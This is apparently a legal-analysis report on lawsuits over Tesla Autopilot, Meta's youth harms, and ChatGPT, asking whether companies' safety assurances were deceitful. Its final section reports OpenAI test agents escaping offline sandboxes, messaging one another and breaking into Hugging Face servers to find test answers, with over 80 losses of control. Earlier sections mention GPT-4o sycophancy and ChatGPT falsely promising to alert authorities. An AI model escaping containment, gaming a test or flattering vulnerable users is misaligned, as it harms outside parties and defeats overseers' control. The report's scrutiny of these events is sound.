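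During the trial, the publicity became less important to the case for punishment. According to Tesla's motion to overturn the verdict (Tesla, 2025), Bloom let jurors use some of Musk's statements to decide what an ordinary consumer would expect the car to do. But she ruled that the statements could not support punitive damages, because McGee had never heard them, so they had not caused the crash. She also ruled that punitive damages could not rest on the plaintiffs' accusation that Tesla had concealed data from McGee's car, since any concealment would have happened after the crash. Both rulings fit *State Farm*'s requirement that a court punish only conduct that harmed the plaintiff.

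In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67 percent responsible and Tesla 33 percent. It set compensatory damages at $129 million, of which Tesla owed about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages, Michigan Public (2025) reported. Tesla had earlier refused to settle for $60 million, according to Fortune (2025).

Jurors may have punished Tesla partly for things that Bloom had ruled out. Tesla complained that the plaintiffs' lawyers dwelt on Musk's statements in their closing argument and said the missing data showed "consciousness of guilt". It also quoted Cummings, who had told the press she thought the jurors were punishing Tesla for a "cover up" of data. Cummings was not on the jury, and Tesla said the data had never been lost. Nobody can be sure why the jurors awarded the $200 million, but Bloom had not allowed them to punish Tesla for lying about Autopilot.

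### Tesla's defense and its appeal

Tesla argued that the plaintiffs had presented Musk's forecasts about future cars as claims about the 2019 Model S. It had a point about at least one statement. Bloom's order says that two days before the crash, Musk claimed Autopilot did not need to monitor drivers, but in the passage it quotes, he expected the system to need to detect hands on the wheel "for at least six months". But Tesla's argument does not cover Musk's 2016 claim that cars on Autopilot were *already* safer than people. Tesla says that Bloom excluded statements that were clearly about the future and admitted those about Autopilot generally, and that the plaintiffs' lawyers repeatedly went beyond those limits.

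Tesla had also done real safety work. It had tested Autopilot, considered how drivers might misuse it, and, since 2016, disabled the system for drivers who ignored repeated warnings. In the last 75 seconds before the crash, McGee's car gave him one audible alert and four visual ones. Tesla argued that the plaintiffs had shown, at most, that experts disagreed about whether it had done enough. It had designed its emergency braking to respond to vehicles ahead in the same lane, and it said no car sold in 2019 could have prevented the crash. But McGee's 23 strikeouts suggest that a determined driver could easily get around the main safeguard, and Tesla could have seen this in its records.

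In February 2026 Bloom upheld the verdict, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal. Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama, and in July several outside groups filed briefs supporting the company. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that Tesla did nothing reprehensible. Florida's attorney general, who had sued OpenAI a month earlier, asked the court to throw out the whole judgment, with support from Alabama and Georgia, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The appeal was still pending in August 2026.

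The judges may reduce the punitive damages even if they uphold the verdict. Tesla says Florida law caps punitive damages at three times the compensation it owes, which would reduce them from $200 million to about $128 million. The plaintiffs calculate the cap from the full $129 million in compensation, including McGee's share, which would leave the punitive damages unchanged. The ratio of punitive to compensatory damages is about 4.7:1 on Tesla's figures and less than 2:1 on the plaintiffs'.

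### A regulator's finding about the name

The California Department of Motor Vehicles went further than the jury on Tesla's marketing. In December 2025 it adopted an administrative judge's decision that Tesla had violated state law by using the terms "autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" misleadingly, according to the DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025). Electrek (2026) reported that the judge wrote that the names followed an unlawful tradition of "intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers". Tesla had argued that the agency had known about the name "Autopilot" since 2014 and "Full Self-Driving" since 2016.

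The word "intentionally" brings this close to a finding of deceit, but nobody had to show that a driver relied on the names or that the names caused a crash. The remark is also about how products were named, and it does not identify an executive who knew that a particular statement was false. Someone suing for fraud would still have to prove reliance, causation and knowledge.

The judge proposed suspending Tesla's licenses to make and sell cars in California for 30 days, but the California DMV first gave the company time to change its marketing. Tesla avoided the suspension because by February 2026 it had stopped using "Autopilot" to market its cars in the state and had made clear that "Full Self-Driving" requires supervision, according to the DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026).

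### New Mexico's case against Meta

New Mexico sued Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, in December 2023. According to the New Mexico Department of Justice's *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026), the main allegation of dishonesty was that Meta publicly described its platforms as safe for children despite repeated warnings from its own employees and outside child-safety experts. The state also alleged that Meta's recommendation systems steered children toward predatory adults and sexually explicit material. Section 230, a federal law, generally shields platforms from liability for what their users post, so the state sued over Meta's own statements and design choices.

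Meta's lawyers replied that the company discloses risks and tries to remove harmful material, but acknowledged that some gets through, according to CBS News. This defense is reasonable against a charge that Meta ignored the danger but weaker against a charge of deception, because a company can work hard on a problem and still mislead parents about how much of it remains.

On March 24, 2026, after a trial of nearly seven weeks, jurors found that Meta had made false or misleading statements. They also found that it used "unconscionable" practices that took unfair advantage of children's vulnerability and inexperience, according to Fortune (2026). Quartz reported that the jurors found 37,500 willful violations of each of two provisions. At the maximum of $5,000 per violation, the penalties came to $375 million. If the two provisions correspond to the two findings, $187.5 million of that was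 for false or misleading statements.

The jury's figure of 37,500 violations was an estimate. One juror said it reflected how many New Mexico teenagers the panel thought might have been affected, so the jury did not identify that many separate false statements or families who had believed one. The state had used a figure of 208,000 monthly teenage users, which it said came from Meta, and had asked for about $2 billion.

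Attorney General Raúl Torrez said after the verdict that Meta's executives "lied to the public about what they knew", according to JURIST's *US state court fines Meta for violating New Mexico consumer protection law* (2026). The verdict supports him only in part, because a statement can be misleading without being a lie, and in some states, such as Florida, a "willful" violation need not be knowing. To treat the verdict as proof of deceit, a lawyer would need to show that the New Mexico jurors had to find actual knowledge.

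Meta said it would appeal. In a second phase without a jury, Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled that the company's platforms were a public nuisance, meaning an ongoing harm to the community that a court can order stopped. He ordered Meta to pay another $567 million to address harm to young people's mental health and to make supervised changes over five years. That brought the total to $942 million, but the total doesn't measure the jury's view of Meta's honesty, because the judge's nuisance ruling concerned the danger of the platforms.

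### "Malice, oppression or fraud" in Los Angeles

The day after the New Mexico verdict, a Los Angeles jury decided the first of thousands of similar lawsuits against social media companies in the state court there. A 20-year-old woman, K.G.M., said that using social media as a child had addicted her and worsened her mental health. TikTok and Snap settled before trial, leaving Meta and Google, the owner of YouTube, as defendants. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and the head of Instagram, Adam Mosseri, testified.

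The jurors found that Meta and Google "knew or should reasonably have known" that their apps were dangerous or likely to be dangerous to minors, and had failed to warn adequately, according to MLex. This wording also covers a company that was careless and did not know, so the finding alone does not show what anyone at either company believed. Some reports nevertheless described it as a finding that the companies knew.

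To award punitive damages, the jury also had to find "malice, oppression or fraud", the three grounds in California's statute. The Lanier Law Firm's *Jury Orders $3 Million in Punitive Damages Against Meta and YouTube*, a statement by the plaintiff's lawyers, changes the "or" to "and", but MLex and other news outlets reported "or". The difference is important because "or" meant that jurors who thought the companies had consciously disregarded children's safety could answer yes without believing that anyone had lied. The Daily Journal's *Landmark verdict targets social media design, awards $6 million* (2026) described the finding simply as malice, which fits a case about negligent design better than fraud does.

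The jury awarded K.G.M. $3 million in compensation, 70 percent of it from Meta and 30 percent from Google. It added $3 million in punitive damages, divided the same way, so the ratio of punitive to compensatory damages was 1:1 for each company. The judge had the final say over the amounts, according to CPR News' *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable* (2026).

Meta said that teenagers' mental health was "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app", according to Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026). Google said that YouTube was a streaming platform, not a social media site. The jurors could find each company liable even if K.G.M.'s harm had other causes, because the company's negligence only had to be a substantial factor in it. They deliberated for more than 40 hours and split 10–2 on the negligence questions, according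 to the Daily Journal. One juror said afterward that they had wanted the companies "to feel it". Both companies said they would appeal.

### Meta's settlement with the states

Another trial might have given a clearer answer about deception. In August 2026 a federal court in Oakland was hearing claims by California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey that Meta had violated their consumer-protection laws. On August 26 Meta agreed to settle and denied wrongdoing, according to The Star's *Meta reaches $16.68 billion settlement over social media harms to children* (2026).

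Reports give different totals because the agreement covers several disputes. Meta will pay up to $16.7 billion to resolve the Oakland case and up to $18 billion in all, according to Insurance Journal's *Meta Agrees to Pay Up to $18 Billion Over Social Media Claims* (2026). It also agreed to limit how long young people can scroll and to require parental consent before they turn off certain safety settings. The deal still needed court approval, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026).

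The attorneys general said in their announcement that Meta had "intentionally deceived the public" for years, according to Ortutay and Chan. No jury or judge in Oakland decided whether that was true. A company may settle to avoid the risk of a worse verdict, the cost of further trials or more damaging publicity. Meta's share price rose 2.3 percent in early trading after the announcement. The settlement leaves thousands of lawsuits by individuals and school districts unresolved, according to EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026). Lawyers in those cases generally cannot use the settlement to prove that Meta was at fault.

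### What this means for AI developers

State attorneys general will probably find it easier than injured people to win a verdict that an AI developer's safety claims were deceptive. New Mexico did not have to show that any parent had read and trusted a particular statement. Several states have brought similar suits against OpenAI. Bystanders are in the weakest position. If a chatbot helps someone plan an attack, the victims have probably never read the developer's assurances, just as Benavides had never relied on Tesla's.

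A developer's publicity can still count against it in a bystander's case. Tesla's jury could consider some of Musk's statements when deciding what a reasonable buyer would expect of the car, and a jury could likewise use an AI developer's advertising to decide what users expect of a chatbot. If the expectation is reasonable and the product falls short, the developer may owe compensation for a defective design even if every statement was sincere. The *Banner* judges refused to punish Tesla for lacking technology "that it did not advertise and that did not exist", but a developer that advertised a safeguard it did not have could not rely on that reasoning.

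Plaintiffs who want a finding of deceit should ask the judge to put a separate question about fraud to the jury. If K.G.M.'s jurors had answered one, lawyers would know whether her punitive damages were for lying. But jurors who agree that a company behaved terribly may disagree about whether it lied, so a plaintiff who mainly wants the money may prefer a single question covering all three grounds.

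None of these verdicts binds a court in a later case against an AI developer, and juries do not explain their reasons, so other judges have little to follow. Bloom's written rulings are more useful because they give reasons, though other judges may disagree with them. A decision by the Eleventh Circuit would carry more weight, but it may never discuss deceit, because the court could follow *Banner* and hold that Tesla's compliance with industry standards rules out punitive damages. A plaintiff can cite *Benavides* to show that one judge let a jury punish a company that had ignored warnings about misuse, but not to show that $200 million was a lawful amount.

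## What do the ChatGPT lawsuits say OpenAI claimed and knew?

States are now suing OpenAI much as they sued Meta, and dozens of people have also sued over deaths and injuries they blame on ChatGPT. The states accuse the company of calling ChatGPT safe despite knowing of serious dangers. But so far the public evidence rarely shows what the people behind a particular assurance believed when they made it. OpenAI's assurances to parents are fairly specific, but most of the evidence about what insiders knew concerns a hurried launch in 2024 and what Sam Altman, the chief executive, told his board.

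### Who is suing, and for what

The private suits came first. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI in California in August 2025. That November, two advocacy groups filed seven more suits there on behalf of teenagers and adults, with claims including wrongful death and assisted suicide, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025). Many of the California cases are now part of a coordinated proceeding in San Francisco. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that one of the groups filed four more suits in October 2026 and expects them to join that proceeding.

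Florida sued OpenAI and Altman on June 1, 2026. Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed on October 14, each in its own courts. Texas sued the company and Altman on October 23. Other cases concern shootings at Florida State University and in Tumbler Ridge. California has also sued over OpenAI's experimental agents.

The eight states want civil penalties, damages and court orders changing how ChatGPT works, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). Texas wants up to $10,000 per violation, according to Smalley's *Texas sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about safety* (2026). Private plaintiffs can ask for punitive damages, as Jane Doe does in her suit over the former boyfriend who stalked her.

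Florida asks for both civil penalties and punitive damages, but it may have asked for punitive damages too early, since plaintiffs there must ordinarily point to some evidence first. The Florida Attorney General only "reserves the right" to seek them in the counts for gross negligence, defective design and failure to warn, but the list of demands at the end of the complaint includes them outright. OpenAI could ask the judge to strike that demand until Florida produces its evidence.

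Ten states make the same accusation, but they are not ten independent sources. Bernard and Hendrix point out that the eight October complaints come from the same outside lawyers and share long identical passages. Florida attributed OpenAI's success to "a web of deceit and the exploitation of users (including Floridians)", and Texas repeated the sentence with "Texans" in place of "Floridians". The sources cited in Florida's footnotes are mostly press reports. Florida also says it alleges everything except the defendants' public statements "upon information and belief".

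### What OpenAI told parents

The Florida Attorney General quotes a statement on OpenAI's website that safety is "core to our mission". A court would probably treat that as puffery, along with slogans like "built with safety in mind". OpenAI made more specific claims about teenagers. It advertised on LinkedIn that "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default", and told parents that the product included "always-on teen safety protections and additional parental controls", according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*.

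"Helps" is a cautious word, because a safeguard can help keep people safe and still fail some of them, as seat belts do. "Always-on" is a claim of fact, which Florida disputes. It alleges that the free version of ChatGPT had no age check and that the paid version asked for an age without verifying it. Parents received alerts only if someone had linked their account to the child's, and then only in "limited situations".

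If the protections worked only on accounts that OpenAI recognized as belonging to teenagers, and the company knew it missed many of them, "always-on" would be at least a half-truth, and anyone who approved the advertisement knowing this may have been lying. OpenAI might answer that the important protections covered users of every age, or that it had other ways of identifying teenagers. Its engineering records should show whether either answer is true.

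Florida relies mainly on outside research to show that OpenAI knew ChatGPT was unsafe for teenagers. In one study, published in August 2025, researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate posed as teenagers. ChatGPT typically gave a brief warning and then detailed plans for drug use, extreme dieting or self-injury. It also wrote three suicide notes for an invented 13-year-old girl.

Because the study was public, OpenAI would have trouble claiming it could not have learned of the problem. But the study does not show what the people who approved the advertisement believed. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, the month after the study appeared, and those people may have thought the new protections had fixed the worst failures.

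The advertisement mentions parental controls, so OpenAI presumably published it in September 2025 or later, after Adam Raine's parents had sued. They and other families whose children were harmed before it appeared could not have relied on it, so they would need to find an earlier assurance.

In August 2026 OpenAI released ChatGPT for Teens, with stronger protections around suicide and sexual conversations. All the incidents in the eight states' complaints may predate that release, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). The states reply that it is far from clear the current version is any less dangerous. In October Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, reported that some of the new protections did not work as intended. If OpenAI managers read that report, confirm its findings and keep promising parents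 the same protections, a future plaintiff will have better evidence of deceit than Florida has now.

ChatGPT itself also gives assurances. Florida repeats an allegation from a suit over the death of Joshua Enneking, who used ChatGPT before his suicide in 2025. ChatGPT allegedly told him that it would alert the authorities if he gave specific and imminent plans, but did not alert them. That assurance was definite, concerned safety and reached the person at risk. But no OpenAI employee wrote it, and perhaps none knew of it, so it would be deceit only if someone at the company had learned that ChatGPT was making such promises and let it continue.

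### How OpenAI tested GPT-4o

Several of the people in these cases used GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in spring 2024. The Florida Attorney General alleges that OpenAI learned Google was about to release a new model and moved its own launch to the day before. Florida says GPT-4o needed months of safety testing and got one week. When safety staff asked for more time, Altman "personally overruled them". An employee is quoted as saying colleagues planned the launch party "prior to knowing if it was safe to launch". The preparedness team, which tests models for catastrophic risks, later called the process "squeezed" and "not the best way to do it".

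Florida cites a July 2024 article on the technology news site Futurism for the employee's remark about the party. The article summarized a *Washington Post* report based on unnamed insiders, and OpenAI told the *Post* that it had not cut corners on safety. The insiders may well be right, but a jury would need to hear from them directly. Florida gives no source for its claim that Altman overruled the safety staff, though there should be messages or witnesses if he did. This gap is serious because Altman is an officer whose decisions could expose the company to punitive damages.

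The launch party is weaker evidence than it sounds, because companies book venues before they have final results and can cancel. Still, planning it early suggests that managers expected to launch whatever the tests found, which would be evidence of indifference to safety. The complaint about being "squeezed" deserves more weight because it came from people who knew the process well. But testers who say they were rushed are not saying that they skipped tests or thought the model was unsafe. An executive could have known about the complaint and honestly believed that a week was enough.

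The tests may also have had little to do with the harm. Spending longer checking whether GPT-4o could help someone build a weapon would not necessarily have shown how it behaved with a suicidal teenager. Florida itself dates the "sycophancy" feature, ChatGPT's tendency to flatter and agree with users, to 2025. If that is right, longer tests in spring 2024 could not have found it. OpenAI acknowledged on April 29, 2025 that GPT-4o had "skewed toward responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous". The acknowledgment is good evidence of what OpenAI knew from that day on, but it also disclosed the problem to the public.

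Florida accuses OpenAI of "falsely representing that ChatGPT goes through adequate safety testing", but in that count it quotes no statement in which OpenAI said so. The closest it comes elsewhere in the complaint is to say that OpenAI's safety framework required extensive evaluation by experts and outside auditors for high-risk systems, but it does not say that OpenAI had classed GPT-4o as high-risk. Without a statement about the testing, a one-week evaluation may show carelessness or disregard for safety but not deceit. A plaintiff should look for a launch announcement, sales presentation or system card that described the tests, and find out who approved it.

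The private plaintiffs' allegation relates more directly to the harm. They say OpenAI released GPT-4o despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic and psychologically manipulative", according to a press release from their lawyers quoted by MLex. A warning like that, sent to an executive before the launch, would be much stronger evidence than the story about the party. It would also contradict Florida's suggestion that the sycophancy began in 2025. The press release is only the lawyers' account, and the plaintiffs still have to produce the warnings or a witness who gave them.

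Some critics have given their names, which makes them more useful as witnesses. William Saunders, a former member of the superalignment team, said that OpenAI had put "newer, shinier products" first. Jan Leike, who led that team, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Both were in a position to see how the company allocated staff and money. But their criticism of OpenAI's priorities doesn't by itself show that the company said anything false about those priorities.

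### What Altman told the board

The allegations about Altman's honesty are more detailed, and some come from sworn testimony. According to the Florida Attorney General, Altman assured the board in December 2022 that a safety panel had approved many features of GPT-4, an earlier model. When directors asked for proof, they learned that the panel had not approved some of them. At the same meeting, Altman allegedly failed to mention that OpenAI had released a product without completing a required safety review.

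Florida says that in 2023 Altman told a senior colleague that another model did not need a safety review, citing legal advice. When someone asked OpenAI's general counsel about this, he replied, "ugh … confused where sam got that impression." Florida took this exchange from an April 2026 *New Yorker* article, which appears to be its main source for the other incidents too.

The board fired Altman in November 2023 after concluding that he was not candid with it. Ilya Sutskever, then the chief scientist, had written to directors that Altman showed "a consistent pattern of lying". Helen Toner, a director at the time, later said on a podcast that Altman had in some cases been "outright lying to the board". Tasha McCauley, another director, testified in the *Musk* trial that he had fostered a "toxic culture of lying".

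Altman testified at the same trial that he was "an honest and trustworthy business person". OpenAI hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate his firing. In March 2024, OpenAI announced that WilmerHale had concluded the board acted because of a breakdown in trust, not because of concerns about product safety or statements to customers. Florida objects that the investigators never produced a written report.

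The general counsel's message is probably the best single piece of evidence, because he wrote it at the time and had no obvious reason to pretend to be confused. It doesn't establish whether Altman lied or misunderstood what a lawyer had told him. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever had firsthand experience of Altman, but they had also helped fire him and lost the dispute that followed. Their accounts support one another more on his general conduct than on any particular safety review.

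Even if Altman lied to the board, that would not prove that OpenAI lied to its users. A teenager who used ChatGPT in 2025 had not heard what Altman told directors in December 2022 and could not have relied on it. Under *State Farm*, a court may punish only the conduct that harmed the plaintiff, so plaintiffs would have to show that the board would have stopped or changed the product that harmed them if it had known the truth. This is difficult for users of GPT-4o because the board allegations concern earlier models, and most of those directors had left before OpenAI launched GPT-4o.

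The allegations could help a plaintiff more narrowly if Altman had publicly told customers that the safety panel approved certain features when it had not. The plaintiff could use the board evidence to prove that Altman knew the panel had not approved them. But courts generally do not let lawyers argue that a person lied on one occasion because he lied on another.

### How Florida pleaded fraud

Only one of Florida's ten counts, fraudulent misrepresentation, requires proof that someone lied. Florida brings that count against OpenAI but not Altman, which is surprising because some thirty paragraphs of the complaint attack his character. Florida does sue him for deceptive trade practices, negligence and other wrongs.

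In the fraud count, the Florida Attorney General alleges that OpenAI "has known, or should have known", that ChatGPT was not safe for teenagers. OpenAI lied if it knew this while telling parents the opposite, but "should have known" describes only negligence. A jury could therefore find the allegation true and still think that everyone at OpenAI had been sincere.

Florida makes a firmer allegation in its deceptive practices count, where it does not need to prove intent. There it says the defendants "have known" that their statements were false. It could amend the fraud count to match, but it may not have to, because some older Florida decisions allow a fraud claim against a speaker who should have known that a statement was untrue. But even if the fraud count survives on that basis, it would not establish that the deceit was *intentional*.

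The fraud count also changes what OpenAI said. OpenAI advertised that ChatGPT "helps keep teens safe by default", but the count later describes this as a representation that "ChatGPT is safe for teenagers in Florida to use". The second statement is much easier to disprove, since a single serious failure might be enough. OpenAI will probably insist on its original wording.

Florida's rules require plaintiffs to describe fraud in detail. In this count, Florida says that consumers relied on OpenAI's assurances and that minors then harmed themselves. But it does not name a parent who read the advertisement, a child who was harmed afterward, or an employee who knew the advertisement was false. Those omissions matter less for the deceptive-practices count, which could succeed if the advertisement was likely to mislead a reasonable parent.

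Attorneys general have been blunter outside court. Brenna Bird of Iowa said that OpenAI was "lying to Iowans", according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). James Uthmeier of Florida said that the company and Altman had "ignored internal and external safety warnings", according to Fortune's *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman over allegations of marketing ChatGPT* (2026). Bird accused OpenAI of deceit, while Uthmeier described disregard for safety. Bird's suit relies on a consumer-protection law, so Iowa might win without proving that OpenAI lied.

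### OpenAI's defenses and the rulings so far

In public, OpenAI has mostly described its safeguards. When a group of attorneys general began investigating it in June 2026, the company said it took their concerns seriously and was cooperating, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026). After the eight states sued, it said that it had "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that "no system can be perfect". It listed parental controls, break reminders and age-appropriate protections in its models. It told Smalley that it worked closely with experts to keep improving ChatGPT, and that policies on AI should apply to the whole industry.

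Like Meta's defense in New Mexico, this defense works better against a charge of indifference than a charge of deceit. Admitting that no system is perfect helps a little, but parents already know that, and the admission would not excuse hiding a specific, serious failure.

OpenAI has given more detailed legal arguments in the cases over the Florida State University shooting, in which a student, Phoenix Ikner, killed two people and injured six in April 2025. According to the Florida Attorney General, ChatGPT had told Ikner when the student union was busiest and how his gun worked. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss one victim's suit, arguing that it could not have known what Ikner planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting.

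OpenAI later asked the court to dismiss three such suits. This time it argued that a chatbot is not liable when someone uses factual information to commit a crime, and that ChatGPT is not a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. OpenAI has also invoked freedom of speech, but one victim's widow has told the court that the First Amendment cannot shield the company's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

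These arguments could defeat many claims about ChatGPT's design or OpenAI's failure to act, but they would be weaker against a claim of deceit. A company with no duty to warn the public still has a duty not to lie to it. Product liability law does not apply if ChatGPT is not a product, but fraud law also covers services. And while the First Amendment may protect some chatbot output, it does not protect a company's fraudulent advertising.

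The shooting victims are unlikely to benefit from this difference. Like Naibel Benavides Leon in the Tesla case, they were bystanders, and probably none of them had relied on anything OpenAI said about safety. A parent who let a child use ChatGPT after reading the LinkedIn advertisement would have a much stronger fraud claim. OpenAI could still dispute causation, perhaps by arguing that the parent would have allowed it anyway or that the child was already in danger for other reasons.

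In September 2026, a federal judge sent Florida's own suit back to state court without deciding whether OpenAI had misled anyone (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). Later that month, Florida asked for a temporary injunction that would keep minors off ChatGPT and stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails (Stan, 2026, *Stop calling it safe*). The motion was still undecided in November, according to Digital Policy Alert's case history, *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer* (2026).

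### Which allegations would show deceit

The table sorts the main allegations by what they would show if a plaintiff proved them.

| Allegation | What it would show | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Someone approved the "always-on" claim knowing that many teenagers were unprotected | Deceit | The person, and proof of what they knew |
| OpenAI called GPT-4o's testing adequate without believing it | Deceit | The statement itself |
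| Altman told directors that a safety panel had approved features, knowing it had not | Deceit of the board | A link to any user's injury |
| OpenAI released GPT-4o despite warnings that it was manipulative | Conscious disregard of safety | The warnings, their dates and who received them |
| Altman overruled safety staff who wanted more time | Conscious disregard, if he knew of a serious danger | A source, and the staff's reasons |
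| OpenAI let children use ChatGPT without checking their ages | Conscious disregard, or only negligence | What executives knew about the danger |
| OpenAI said that safety was "core to our mission" | Optimism | A definite fact that the slogan contradicts |
| Altman compared GPT-5 to a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket" | Optimism | A definite fact that the comparison contradicts |

The table leaves out OpenAI's pledge of computing power for safety research, which turns on what the company intended in July 2023.

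Florida and Texas also emphasize Altman's 2015 remark that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world" but would produce great companies first. The remark is poor evidence of deceit. Altman made it in public, seven years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so he was not hiding his fears. Someone can also worry that a future AI will destroy humanity and sincerely believe that a present-day chatbot is safe for a teenager.

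The warnings about GPT-4o could become evidence of deceit as well as disregard for safety. Suppose an executive read in 2024 that the model manipulated vulnerable users, did nothing about it, and approved the advertisement to parents in late 2025. The release would show disregard, and the warning would help prove that the executive did not believe the advertisement. Before spending much time on the launch party, the plaintiffs' lawyers should therefore ask who approved the advertisement and what that person had read.

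## What did OpenAI say about containing its experimental agents?

OpenAI has also made assurances about models that the public cannot use. It tests AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, in sandboxes. These are isolated computers meant to keep the agents away from other people's systems. If a sandbox fails, the agents can harm people who have never used ChatGPT. In November 2026, California accused OpenAI of falsely telling the public that these tests were strictly controlled. Whether that was deceit depends heavily on when OpenAI gave each assurance, because it could have believed an assurance in April and known by August that it was false.

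### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could break into computer systems. One was a research model it never intended to release. The agents were supposed to work separately and offline. Instead, many got onto the internet, left messages for one another and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for the answers to their test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), no human directed them to do this.

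METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, found that roughly 700 agents took part in the attack and about 1,200 exchanged messages, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data.

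Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and announced it on July 16. On July 19 a security alert at OpenAI flagged unusual activity on the company's own systems, and the next day its investigators connected that activity to Hugging Face. They made the connection when OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them because the attackers had used them. Willison (2026) describes this in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, based on a talk OpenAI gave in August. OpenAI announced on July 21 that it was responsible.

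California says OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. But in the July 21 announcement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally". The alert was OpenAI's own, but it came three days after Hugging Face had gone public. A hurried reader might think OpenAI had caught the attack itself, because the sentence directly follows a description of the break-in at Hugging Face. But the next paragraph credits Hugging Face with detecting and stopping the attack, so a court would probably find OpenAI's sentence ambiguous rather than false.

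### What California alleges

California Attorney General Rob Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on November 16, alleges that OpenAI "misled and endangered the public". It says OpenAI gave assurances that it ran its experiments "under strict control and with constant oversight", with robust monitoring and sandboxes strong enough to hold the models. California alleges that the company broke its own policies and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards were inadequate. In particular, it allegedly failed to set up the continuous monitoring that its safety framework calls for, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026).

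"Strict control" and "constant oversight" are the state's paraphrase of OpenAI's assurances. In the introduction to the complaint, Bonta's lawyers do not quote the assurances, date them or name anyone who gave them. A claim of deceit would depend on those details. For example, "we monitor every experiment" would be a claim of fact, while "we take containment seriously" would probably be puffery. California says the assurances covered the development of OpenAI's "AI products". OpenAI could reply that a research model it never meant to sell was not a product, but that reply would fail if the company had described its research sandboxes as secure.

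The state also alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" of earlier escapes. Only "ignored" fits a claim of deceit, because it implies that OpenAI knew about the signs. Florida's fraud count against OpenAI also leaves open whether the company knew.

California can leave the point open because it is not suing for fraud. It is suing under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which does not require proof of intent to deceive, and under public nuisance law. It wants a court order, the return of profits and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities. It has not asked for punitive damages.

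### More than 80 losses of control

California alleges that OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The company had publicly reported only a fraction of these incidents, according to J News Network's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing controls* (2026).

If the figure is right, the Hugging Face attack was not an isolated incident. But the figure doesn't show how serious the other incidents were, or when OpenAI learned of them. After July, the company reviewed old test records with monitoring tools it had improved using what it had learned. If, for example, it found 60 of the 80 incidents that way in September, they would help prove that its sandboxes were unreliable in June, but not that anyone who praised them then was lying.

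The penalties may depend less on the number of incidents than on the number of people OpenAI misled. If each loss of control counted as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would total only about $400,000. A court that counted misled Californians, much as New Mexico's jury estimated how many teenagers Meta had affected, could reach a far larger total.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit appeared to "single out OpenAI" for a problem that every major AI lab had identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). He also said that since the attack the company had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified affected organizations and strengthened its safeguards. OpenAI had not yet responded in court when J News Network reported the filing, and the allegations remain untested.

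Pusateri's first point has some support, since Anthropic and Meta have both said that their models hacked real systems during testing. That helps OpenAI against a charge of unusual carelessness, but not against a charge of misleading the public. It may even strengthen the second charge, because if no lab can reliably contain its agents, a lab that claimed strict control was claiming an exceptional ability.

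The independent report does not establish what OpenAI knew beforehand either. OpenAI asked METR and another research group, Redwood Research, to look only at events from July 7 to July 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The earliest warnings came in May and June, before the period they reviewed.

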